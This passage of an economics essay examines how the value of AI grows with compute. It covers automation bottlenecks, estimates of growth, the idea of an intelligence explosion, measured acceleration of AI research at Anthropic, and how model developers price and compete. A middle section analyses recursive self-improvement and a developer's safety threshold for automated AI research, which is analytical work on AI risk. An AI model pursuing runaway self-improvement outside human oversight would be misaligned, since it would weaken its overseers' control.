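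Either effect can be stronger. In one of their examples, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. The economy gets ever closer to full automation, yet growth settles at a steady rate. Growth is also steady in the simple model. If the human share of the work halves every ten years, output doubles every ten years.

Two Stanford economists, Charles Jones (one of the authors of the 2017 paper) and Christopher Tonetti, have since put numbers on the effect. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, ask what would happen if machines could do certain tasks in unlimited amounts. If those tasks take a share s of all spending today, output is multiplied by

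(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

At a σ of 0.5 this is the simple formula, with a share of spending in place of a share of hours.

| Tasks that machines do without limit | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of spending | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Cognitive labour, 33% | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 90% of spending | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |
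| 99% of spending | 7.2 times | 100 times | 1,000,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3 and assume that cognitive work earns half of labour's two-thirds share of GDP. Unlimited cognitive work would then make the economy only 19 per cent larger. But nobody has measured σ for the tasks that AI might take over. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for capital and labour as a whole, and at 0.5 the gain would be 50 per cent.

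The 19 per cent gain also leaves out anything the replaced workers go on to do. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and doubled the labour there, the gain would be about 48 per cent at the same σ. Retraining an accountant as an electrician takes years, so the immediate gain is closer to 19 per cent and the eventual gain closer to 48 per cent.

Computers are the obvious precedent. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that people have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. US income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year, so it has roughly tripled over that period. Even if computers caused all of that growth, the elasticity of income with respect to computing power would be only about 0.06.

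The longer history of automation is more encouraging for developers of better models. Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87 per cent of productivity growth in American private business between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if machines had kept improving but had never taken over any new tasks. A more capable model likewise extends machines to new work, while extra inference compute mostly provides more of the work that AI can already do.

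The 87 per cent is a rough figure. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, and the result ranges from 57 per cent to more than 100 per cent of the growth as σ rises from 0.1 to 0.5. In their model, a firm switches to a machine when it costs the same as a worker, so the firm gains only later, as the machine improves. AI may bring gains sooner, because it often costs a small fraction of a person's wage as soon as it can do a task.

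### Once AI can do all the essential work

The simple formula goes to infinity when AI does everything, because it treats AI as free. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) examines the same limit in an economy where AI can do any kind of work but uses up compute to do it.

Restrepo separates work that is essential for growth, such as producing energy or delivering food, from supplementary work, such as hospitality or literature. The economy can keep growing even if the amount of supplementary work stays fixed. He proves that AI eventually takes part in all of the essential work, though people may still do some of it.

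Suppose that an hour of a nurse's work would take 50 units of compute to replace. Employing her frees those 50 units for something else, so she adds as much to output as 50 units of compute would. If all work is essential, total output becomes

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the economy's compute, H is the compute it would take to replace all human workers, and A is the output from one unit of compute. Before this point, computers and people each needed the other, so a shortage of either could hold back both. Now their contributions simply add up. As Q grows, H becomes a negligible part of the total, and doubling the compute doubles the output.

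Value therefore ends up growing in proportion to compute. On Altman's scale, where capability is the logarithm of resources, this means value grows exponentially with capability, but no longer super-exponentially. The steeper growth near full automation ends once no essential tasks still require humans.

Q is the total compute in the economy, not the training compute behind one model. Because AI can already do everything in this economy, more compute produces more work at the same level of ability, as in Altman's picture of a million junior software engineers. An algorithm that halved the compute needed for every task would have the same effect as doubling the number of computers.

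Output can keep growing faster than compute if AI also does the scientific research. It then rises in proportion to compute raised to the power 1 + 1/β, where β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Jones and Tonetti's assumptions correspond to a β of 3 and thus a power of 1.33, so ten times the compute would produce about 21 times the output. The power is constant, so value is again exponential on Altman's scale. Restrepo finds that even in this case, growth explodes only if compute itself grows explosively.

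Jones and Tonetti do find an explosion in growth, because in their model output is invested in more machines and more research, which in turn raise output. If machines eventually do every task, growth keeps speeding up until the formula gives infinite output on a particular date. No real economy could do that, so the formula must fail by then. This doesn't contradict Restrepo, who takes the growth of compute as given. In both models, once machines do everything, doubling the number of machines doubles output if technology is held fixed. Growth explodes because the number and quality of machines grow ever faster, not because each extra machine is worth more than the last.

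The growth explosion could also be slow to arrive. If automation continues at its historical pace, income per person in 2060 would be about 15 per cent above its old trend, according to Jones's slides from May 2026. If machines in every industry improve as fast as computers have, growth would reach 13 per cent a year by 2040, and the explosion would come before 2060.

Some readers think even the faster version is too slow. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, because general-purpose AI will take over tasks much sooner than earlier machines did. Once people are no longer the weak link, a low σ no longer holds back growth. Much then depends on robots, since much of the remaining work is physical.

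*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) objects that Jones and Tonetti's model spreads new ideas across all tasks, when in practice the largest rewards would go to inventors who remove bottlenecks. It also suggests counting AI systems as a new kind of worker whose numbers grow with investment. Both points are reasonable, because a model fitted to tractors and mainframes could easily underestimate a technology that learns new tasks. But a large reward doesn't guarantee an invention. Childcare and nursing have been expensive for decades, and nobody has built a machine that can do either. AI research may have bottlenecks too, and Cunningham and colleagues list human researchers, compute for experiments and data among the candidates.

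### The case for lasting limits

Dario Amodei, who expects AI to do enormous good, made one of the best-known arguments for such limits in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed that people discuss the "marginal returns to intelligence" by asking, for any task, how much being smarter helps, how soon, and what else the task requires. More intelligence may help little if something else is scarce, just as more pilots do little for an air force that has no more planes.

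Amodei lists five things that can limit the benefit:

- Experiments take time, because cells and animals grow at their own speed.
- Some questions need data that nobody has collected.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict.
- Laws, habits and the need for people's consent slow things down.
- Physical laws rule some things out altogether.

He still expects AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. In the simple model, a tenfold speed-up removes 90 per cent of the time research now takes. Even smarter AI could shorten only the remaining 10 per cent, much of which would be spent waiting for experiments.

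In a footnote, Amodei refers to "decreasing marginal returns to intelligence", which is nearly the opposite of Altman's third observation. The footnote doesn't contradict his argument for buying the next model, because that model only has to be worth more than it costs.

The essay drew objections from both directions. In Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen argued that institutional and legal limits will slow progress more than Amodei thinks. In a LessWrong discussion, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a critic argued that nobody can be confident the bottlenecks can't be sped up or avoided. Amodei partly agrees, because he expects some short-run limits to ease over time. For instance, a better laboratory method might replace a slow experiment with a fast one. The critic's point applies well to missing data and slow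 experiments, but not to physical laws.

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu made a much smaller estimate, that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. He multiplied the share of work that AI affects by the average saving on it. He took about 20 per cent of work to be exposed to AI and assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for just under a quarter of that within ten years, or 4.6 per cent of all work. Early experiments with AI tools suggested a saving of 27 per cent on labour costs, or about 14 per cent of total costs. Multiplying 4.6 per cent by 14 per cent gives a productivity gain of about 0.7 per cent over the decade.

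The arithmetic works for small changes, where 1/(1 − f) is very close to 1 + f, but it can't show acceleration because it adds up savings task by task and holds the models' ability fixed. The inputs have also dated quickly. Jones and Tonetti report that Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned several of them in 2024 and got 0.7 points a year instead. Newer evidence also raises the estimate. GPT-5.4's results on GDPval imply a saving of 56 per cent of working time, about twice what Acemoglu assumed. If firms saved that much and used AI for all of the exposed work, his method would give about 6 per cent over ten years, or 0.6 points a year, which is a lot for one technology but still far from explosive growth.

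Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that the main limit is how fast people and organisations can change. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. Their example is medicine, where AI may find new drugs much faster while clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where they wrote that safety-critical industries adopt new technology decades after its invention.

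New firms can help where existing organisations are slow to change, since they can build their procedures around AI from the start and take customers from firms that don't adapt. But a new drug company has to run clinical trials like any other, so competition helps least in the most heavily regulated industries. Kapoor and colleagues also say that analysis should start with finding a bottleneck, and they ask whether regulators could speed up drug testing, for example by accepting more tests on computer simulations.

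Slow adoption could make a training run unprofitable even if society eventually gets the full benefit, because later revenue is worth less to an investor. If a developer pays 10 per cent a year for its capital, a dollar of revenue that arrives in ten years is worth only 39 cents today.

### Which tasks resist, and what share of spending they take

The importance of the remaining human work depends on how much people spend on it. In a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, using one per cent more of an input raises output by that input's share of total spending. If AI's work takes 5 per cent of spending, one per cent more of it adds 0.05 per cent to output. In Restrepo's limit, AI's share approaches 100 per cent, so output grows in proportion to AI's work. By contrast, Jones's slides show that information technology's share of American value added has been about 3 to 4.5 per cent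 since the mid-1980s, because prices fell so fast.

Suppose that AI's work and human work each take half of all spending, and that σ, the elasticity of substitution between them, is 0.5. A tenfold increase in AI's work then raises output by 82 per cent but cuts AI's share of spending from 50 to 9 per cent. The next tenfold increase raises output by only 9 per cent. Large gains resume only if AI takes over some of the work that people still do.

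Nobody knows which tasks AI will automate last. Jones and Tonetti's candidates include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. If tasks like these, with 5 per cent of today's spending, could never be automated, unlimited amounts of everything else would multiply output by 3.6 at their preferred σ, or by 20 at a σ of 0.5. Growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks.

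That holds only if the economy can't grow without more of the work AI can't do. If audiences always insist on a human pianist, the number of concerts may stay fixed while the rest of the economy expands. A shortage of electricians who can repair power stations would be much more serious.

Growth statistics may not show for a long time whether AI will eventually automate everything. When Jones and Tonetti continue the historical pattern, an economy that eventually automates everything and one that never does follow almost the same path for 75 years. Pay in particular jobs could give an earlier sign. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, yet there are now more of them and they earn more. Jones's explanation is that reading scans is only part of the job, so automating it makes the rest more valuable. An ageing population that needs more scans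 may also have helped. In Restrepo's model, pay for a job drops when AI becomes able to do the last of its tasks that only people could do. If radiologists' pay fell sharply while hospitals performed more scans than ever, AI would probably have learned to do the rest of the job.

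## AI that speeds up AI research

AI research has fewer of the bottlenecks that slow down medicine and construction. Trying a new training method doesn't require patients, steel or planning permission, and a program can often score the result. If a better model helps its developer find better training methods, each gain in capability makes the next one cheaper. Capability could then become more valuable to the developer even if customers paid no more for it.

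In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described the extreme case, a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, it could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Whether one would follow depends on how much each improvement helps with the next.

### The dispute over self-improvement

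Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, called this quantity the returns on cognitive reinvestment. He compared it with the first nuclear reactor, which physicists started in Chicago in 1942. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, and some of those split further atoms. If each neutron leads to fewer than one new neutron on average, the reaction dies out. In Chicago the average was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes.

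If the returns for AI are below one, each improvement makes possible only a smaller improvement, which Yudkowsky calls a fizzle. If they are slightly above one, AI gradually speeds up economic growth. If they are far above one, a single system could quickly become much more capable than people. Yudkowsky defends this last possibility, partly by arguing that evolution didn't need exponentially more time to produce each advance in the human brain, though he admits that his summary of that history is very simplified.

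Delays also affect how fast growth happens. A small share of the Chicago neutrons came out late, and without them the reaction would have died down. If each neutron had led to an average of 1.0006 new ones without counting the late ones, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI developer can likewise use a better algorithm in its next training run, but has to wait years for a new chip factory.

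Edward Felten, a computer scientist writing for Princeton's centre for information technology policy, argued that progress in machine design might resemble progress in computer chess. Over more than thirty years, computing power and chess algorithms both improved exponentially, but the programs' Elo ratings rose only linearly. If the same holds for designing machines, intelligence I grows at a rate proportional to log I and reaches roughly T × log T after time T, which is barely faster than linear growth. Increasing T tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, increases intelligence only 15-fold.

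Felten calls this plausible but not certain, and his conclusion depends on his choice of scale. He measured chess programs in Elo, which is the logarithm of playing strength. Playing strength itself improved exponentially. If a machine's output as a designer rose in proportion to its intelligence, growth in intelligence would be exponential too. Chess can't show which scale is the right comparison.

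Others have argued from computational complexity, the study of how fast the computing needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. The writer Ramez Naam suggested that if the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as its makers could design one only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. The essayist Gwern replied in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that such an AI could copy itself to produce one just as intelligent.

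Gwern replies more broadly that hard problems don't imply small consequences. Finding the shortest route through many cities is famously hard, yet programs have found a route through 1.9 million cities that is within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible. Small advantages also add up. A chess program that wins 94 per cent of its games against the world champion would win 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. And an AI that runs into diminishing returns can use more computers.

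These points refute the claim that complexity theory rules out powerful AI, but they don't show that returns exceed one. Using more computers is also an option only for someone who can pay for them.

### The condition for self-sustaining growth

Cunningham and colleagues restate the question in terms of elasticities, which AI companies could measure. They define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. A developer that needs half as much compute as before has doubled its efficiency. Their basic model has three links:

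1. Better algorithms and more training compute produce a more capable model.
2. The more capable model works alongside human researchers to improve the algorithms further.
3. Past improvements affect the next ones directly. They give researchers more to build on, but they also use up the easiest ideas.

Suppose that algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient. Let c be the percentage by which this raises capability, and b the percentage by which 1 per cent more capability raises the amount of improvement researchers make each year. Let a be the direct effect of past improvements on that amount, also in per cent. Growth sustains its own acceleration if

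a + b × c > 1

The threshold is one because an algorithm that is twice as efficient has to gain twice as much efficiency each year to keep the same percentage growth. If the sum is one, efficiency grows exponentially. If it is below one, percentage growth slows unless the developer adds researchers or computers. If it is above one, percentage growth keeps rising even if the developer adds neither.

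In industries from farming to semiconductors, *a* alone is well below one, so steady progress has required ever more research. Good's conclusion doesn't follow even if AI does all the research, because the difficulty of finding new ideas could grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

In this model, Felten's equation corresponds to a sum of 1/log I, which shrinks towards zero as intelligence (I) rises. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger instead, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

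### How strong the loop is

To estimate the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling every year, so 1 per cent more effort eventually yields 1 per cent more efficiency. They also use the slope given earlier, 6.5 points on the Epoch index each time effective compute rises by a factor of e. A 1 per cent improvement in algorithms therefore raises the index by 0.065 points. This puts the threshold at about 15 per cent more research productivity per index point, because at that rate 0.065 points would raise research effort by 1 per cent, enough to produce another 1 per cent improvement.

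They estimate the actual figure at about 9 per cent. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 together with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff reported in a 2026 survey that Claude made them four times as productive. Fourfold growth over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded.

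Self-reports are weak evidence. METR (2026) criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic staff for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. *My picture of the present in AI*, an outside estimate from before the release of Claude Mythos Preview, put the speed-up in research engineering at 1.6 times. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic staff informally estimated their gain from the newest internal models at about 12 times.

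Labour is also only one input to research, because researchers need computers to test their ideas. Cotra assumes for simplicity that labour and computing matter equally, so making researchers four times as fast only doubles research effort. The table spreads each estimate over the same 16 index points.

| Speed-up of researchers | Gain per point if only labour matters | Gain per point if labour and computers matter equally |
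|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 3% | 1.5% |
| 4 times | 9% | 4% |
| 12 times | 17% | 8% |

Only one of the six figures is above 15 per cent, and it is probably too high. The newest internal models presumably score more than 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would spread the twelvefold gain over more points. The figures for 1.6 times are probably too low, because the models available then had gained fewer points.

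The threshold is uncertain. The highest estimate of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues cite is tenfold a year. At that rate, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, and the loop would already be self-sustaining at 9 per cent. But tenfold progress fits the index's actual rise only if the slope is lower, which brings the threshold back up to about 12 per cent. Faster growth in research effort would raise it further. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

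A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a great deal, even though it cannot sustain its own acceleration. At 9 per cent a point, a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms leads to another 0.56 per cent, then 0.32, then 0.18, and so on, totalling about 2.3 per cent. If researchers and computers kept growing at their old rates, effective compute would eventually grow 2.3 times as fast (on a logarithmic scale) as it would without the loop. If each improvement led to another 0.8 times as large, effective compute would grow five times as fast.

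### Anthropic's pace of progress

The best evidence from inside a developer is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. The doubled pace mentioned earlier is their estimate for well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025.

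Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, which could mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress or that rival developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

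The result also depends on models that the public can't use. According to Mowshowitz, a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, with no lasting change of pace, could explain the data from released models alone. Adding recent internal models makes that explanation much harder to defend.

METR attributes perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, though it thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that METR was confident faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

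Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, argues that researchers must have sped up much more than twofold. Training compute is growing at about its old rate, so better algorithms must account for all the extra progress. If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms used to improve threefold, doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve about 3.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a slightly lower range of 2 to 3 times. If labour and computers are equally important, researchers must then work 4 to 9 times as fast. The figure may be 10 by now, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster. She compares this to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes.

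Cotra writes that naively extrapolating this compounding gives superintelligence within a year. That requires the loop to keep strengthening, and a doubled pace doesn't show that it will. The pace could have doubled because each improvement now leads to another half as large, in which case it would level off at the new rate. Or the doubling could be an early part of a much larger speedup, if the loop has just passed the threshold. To tell which is happening, METR would need to see whether the pace keeps rising when Anthropic's staff and computers don't grow any faster.

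Anthropic's safety policy uses a different threshold. As Cotra summarises it, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. A feedback loop well below the self-sustaining level could meet this threshold.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. It was less certain in the private version of the report. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

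On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was unsure. The next day, it amended its share prospectus to say that the company had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading. A forecast is a sensible basis for a safety precaution, but as evidence that the loop is already strong, it is weaker than METR's measurements.

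### Faster research without a faster economy

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. The condition for self-sustaining growth in algorithms includes only the narrow ones.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that algorithmic efficiency grows by 10 per cent a year at first and by 50 per cent a year later. If a 1 per cent improvement in efficiency raises broad capability by 0.5 per cent in the first period but only 0.1 per cent in the second, broad capability grows by 5 per cent a year in both periods, and customers see no acceleration even though research has sped up.

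AI could improve faster at AI research than at other work, because a program can check whether new code trains a model faster, whereas many other jobs require judgement or data that nobody has collected. METR's doubling in task length applies to well-specified tasks, so the acceleration it measures may be largely narrow. But narrow progress might also spread. A system built to do well on benchmarks could discover a way for models to learn new jobs from very few examples, which would help almost every customer.

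Even in a narrow area, progress may be fast at first and then slow. Suppose a training run takes 100 units of compute, half for each of two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total to 55 units, and making it a hundred times as efficient cuts it only to 50.5. In a METR experiment on speeding up the training of a small language model, AI agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors could keep making gains at an estimated cost of $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed. The agents' results come from a single run, but they suggest that spending more on the same agents soon stops helping.

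Work by Gundlach and colleagues suggests that new algorithms help less without larger training runs. If so, a developer with a fixed amount of compute might look for algorithms that suit small runs, but nobody knows how much it would find.

The loop gives an investor more effective compute for the same spending. This doesn't by itself change k, because effective compute already includes better algorithms. If each improvement leads to another half as large, 1 per cent more training compute eventually yields 2 per cent more effective compute, so value would keep pace with training compute at a k of 0.5. But if the extra effective compute mainly makes AI better at AI research, customers gain little from it and k falls.

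## How much of the value the developer keeps

A better model can be worth a great deal to customers but earn very little for the company that trained it. Suppose a model saves an accountant $1,000 a month. If three developers offer equally good models, competition will push the price towards the cost of running them, and the accountant will keep most of the $1,000. Altman's third observation is about the whole $1,000, but a developer has to repay its investors from the part it keeps.

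In most industries, developers have kept a small share of the value they created. Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, estimated that American businesses had kept a minuscule fraction of the gain from new technology as profit. An earlier version of his work put the share at about 2.2 per cent for 1948 to 2001. Innovators kept around 7 per cent at first, and that profit then shrank by about a fifth each year. At 2.2 per cent, a model that has to earn $10 billion must create about $450 billion of value.

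AI developers may keep a larger share of the value than Nordhaus's average, because they can charge for every token. His average includes many ideas that anyone could copy for free, such as a better shop layout.

If a developer always keeps 5 per cent of the total value, its revenue doubles whenever that value doubles, so a small share doesn't by itself lower the elasticity of value to compute (k). But a small share does lower the starting value to the developer, so when k is below 1, larger models stop being profitable sooner. The share may also change as models improve. If total value rises tenfold while the developer's share halves, its revenue rises only fivefold.

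### What buyers pay for a better model

Customers pay more for capability. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, compared the prices of 152 models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software companies can buy access to hundreds of models through one interface. Prices were 3.9 per cent higher for each extra point on a 100-point benchmark index, and about 48 per cent higher for ten extra points.

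On this evidence, price rises exponentially with the score, although Demirer and colleagues caution that the score's points may not be evenly spaced. The score alone explained only a tenth of the variation in prices, and models with the same score could differ in price a hundredfold. Developers also don't keep all of a higher price as profit, since more capable models often cost more to run.

Demand for capability depends heavily on the type of work. In late 2025, the models that people used for programming scored 51 on average, compared with 32 for translation. Customers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimisation, $0.17 for translation and $0.16 for legal work. Ninety per cent of tokens came from models that scored about 60 or less, although the best model available scored above 70.

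Lower prices don't bring in much extra revenue either, at least at first. Demirer and colleagues compared companies that host the same open-weight model and found that a host charging 1 per cent less sold about 1.1 per cent more tokens. At that rate, a 10 per cent price cut would raise a host's revenue by only about 1 per cent. Some of the extra sales were taken from other hosts, and OpenRouter's own software steers traffic towards cheaper ones. A price cut across the whole market would therefore probably reduce total revenue in the short run. Over several years, cheaper tokens may lead firms to find new uses, which these day-to-day comparisons don't measure.

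A developer can keep more of the value by selling several versions at different prices. Suppose a law firm would pay up to $100 a month for the best model and $30 for a weaker one, while a student would pay up to $30 and $20. If running costs are negligible and the developer sells only the best model, it earns the most by charging $100, which only the law firm will pay. If it also sells the weaker model for $20, the law firm could buy that one and be $10 better off, so the developer has to cut the price of the best model to $90. It then earns $110 a month from the two customers, instead of $100 from the law firm alone.

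Then someone releases a free open-weight model as good as the weaker version. The student leaves, and the law firm, which can now get $30 of value for free, will pay at most $70 for the best model. The developer's revenue falls from $110 to $70 even though its best model is as useful as before. The developer can charge only for its model's advantage over the next-best option, and it loses that advantage once the free model catches up.

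In *How should AI be priced?*, economists at the Toulouse School of Economics describe a similar response to open-weight competition. Customers who gain little from AI switch to the cheap open-weight model, those who gain a lot stay, and the proprietary developer cuts its prices for those in between. They also interpret simple per-token pricing as a sign that developers are putting growth ahead of short-term profit. If they are right, developers could keep a larger share of the value later, provided competition allows it.

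Developers' profits might suffer even without perfect competition. MIT Sloan expects high markups while only a few companies sell closed models, and Hao and Merrill go further and assume the developer has a monopoly. Even so, they find that recent growth in training spending maximises profit only if the price customers will pay rises almost in proportion to quality, roughly as quality to the power 0.77. Under their starting assumption, that price rises with the logarithm of quality, developers are already spending too much.

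### How quickly rivals catch up

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, tracked the revenue of individual models on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026. A typical leading model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period, and more than 90 per cent within a year. Newer models from rivals took about four fifths of the lost share, and the developer's own newer models took between a tenth and a third, depending on the method. Price cuts had almost no effect, because developers rarely change the price of an existing model and customers move to better ones.

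Demirer and colleagues' case studies suggest a larger role for a developer's own releases. When Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it took customers mainly from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had little effect on OpenAI's and Google's models. But the charts in these case studies cover only the 20 days before and after each launch, when existing customers upgrade. Rivals have much longer to respond over a full year.

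A model's revenue can hold up while its share falls if total revenue grows fast enough. Paid revenue on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a typical leading model's first year, so the model's revenue fell by only 8 per cent. But OpenRouter grew much faster than OpenAI or Anthropic, and at their growth rates the model's revenue would have fallen by 67 to 78 per cent.

From this, Zhang and Zhang calculate that to repay a model's development cost, a developer with a 60 per cent margin needs annualised revenue of 2.6 to 3.1 times that cost about a month after launch. A model that cost $1 billion would need nearly $3 billion in annualised revenue by then. That is very demanding, but the developer also gains data, methods and infrastructure for its next model. When a release puts a developer ahead of the other leading companies, its lead takes roughly 12 to 17 months to halve. OpenRouter's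 customers can also switch models unusually easily, and large firms with long contracts probably switch more slowly.

Open-weight models set a tighter limit on how much value the developer keeps, because any company with enough computers can host them and compete on price. Epoch AI has estimated that the best open-weight models trail the most capable models by an average of three months. Its estimate for the period since January 2026 is four months, or 8 points on its capabilities index. At 15 points per tenfold increase in effective compute, 8 points corresponds to about 3.4 times the effective compute.

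The gap has narrowed since the first chatbots. According to SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, open models did not match GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024, more than a year after its release, but matched GPT-4o within about seven months. Public benchmarks may understate the gap, however. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions are harder to train for.

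The length of the lead matters a great deal to an investor. If a model cost $1 billion and the developer had to earn all of that back while the model was ahead, a three-month lead would require profits at a rate of $4 billion a year, and a nine-month lead about $1.3 billion a year.

Closed models keep many of their customers after an open one has caught up. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost 87 per cent less than closed models with the same benchmark score, yet accounted for only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025. Customers may stay because they care about privacy, support or reputation, or because closed models are better in ways that benchmarks miss. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will gain ground in repetitive business tasks, while closed developers could pull ahead where they can train directly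 on feedback from their users.

### When a small lead pays heavily

A three-month lead can still be very profitable while it lasts. Zhang and Zhang estimate that an advantage of one standard deviation in capability multiplies a model's sales, relative to its rivals', by about fifteen. The leading models improve by about one standard deviation a year, so a three-month lead would double a model's sales relative to an otherwise identical rival at the same price.

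We can use these figures to estimate roughly how a developer's market share grows with its compute. Effective compute grows about 15-fold a year. If that growth accounts for the yearly improvement, 1 per cent more effective compute raises a very small developer's market share by about 1.04 per cent. For a developer that already has 27 per cent of the market, the gain is about 0.76 per cent, because there are fewer customers left to win. A small company's sales could therefore grow in proportion to its compute even if the value of AI to society grew much more slowly.

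That calculation assumes rivals' effective compute stays the same. If every developer raises effective compute by 1 per cent, market shares don't change, and each developer's revenue grows only as much as total customer spending on AI. The chance to take share from rivals could help explain why each developer finds the next model so attractive. It also means that a high return for one company is weak evidence of a high return for the industry.

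Some contests are more extreme because the winner takes everything. Suppose two developers have each spent $6 billion competing for a $10 billion government contract that will go to the model with the higher score. If the developer that is slightly behind can win the contract by spending another $1 billion, that is an excellent investment, since its first $6 billion is gone either way. Its rival then faces the same choice, even though the two have already spent more than the contract is worth. Almost any further step can therefore make sense for one company while the two together lose money.

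The payoff from winning a race with AI often goes to the developer's customer. For example, two drug companies may race for a patent, and the one with the better AI model may get there first. If both can rent the same model, its developer earns ordinary token fees from each of them and the winner keeps the patent. To collect more, the developer would have to sell exclusively to one company or do the research itself.

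A lead might also reinforce itself. In the January 2026 version of their paper, Zhang and Zhang model a market in which better models attract more users, whose feedback makes the models better still. One company ends up dominating if feedback improves models quickly enough relative to how fast old data lose their usefulness. No company had come to dominate OpenRouter by the end of 2025. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share at some point that year.

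### Whether developers invest too much or too little

When a developer wins a customer from a rival, it counts all of the profit as a gain, but part of that profit has only moved from one company to another. This encourages developers to invest more than is best for society. But customers also gain from better models in ways they don't pay for, and a developer that ignores those gains will invest too little.

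Zhang and Zhang compare the two effects for a small improvement in capability. Let s be the developer's share of the market and s₀ the share held by free, open-weight and minor models, which they assume earn no profit. If developers set prices in the standard way for this kind of market, then

profit taken from rivals ÷ customers' unpaid gains = (1 − s₀ − s) ÷ (1 − s)

With s at 27 per cent and s₀ at 19 per cent, the ratio is 0.74, so the developer takes 74 cents of profit from its rivals for every dollar that customers gain without paying for it. Because the customers' gains are larger, a small improvement is worth about 17 per cent more to society than to the developer, and developers invest slightly too little.

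The whole difference comes from s₀. When a customer leaves an open-weight model that somebody was hosting at cost, the customer gains and nobody loses profit. If s₀ were zero, the two effects would cancel exactly. The ratio stays below 1 under other assumptions about margins and price sensitivity, ranging from 0.15 to 0.89.

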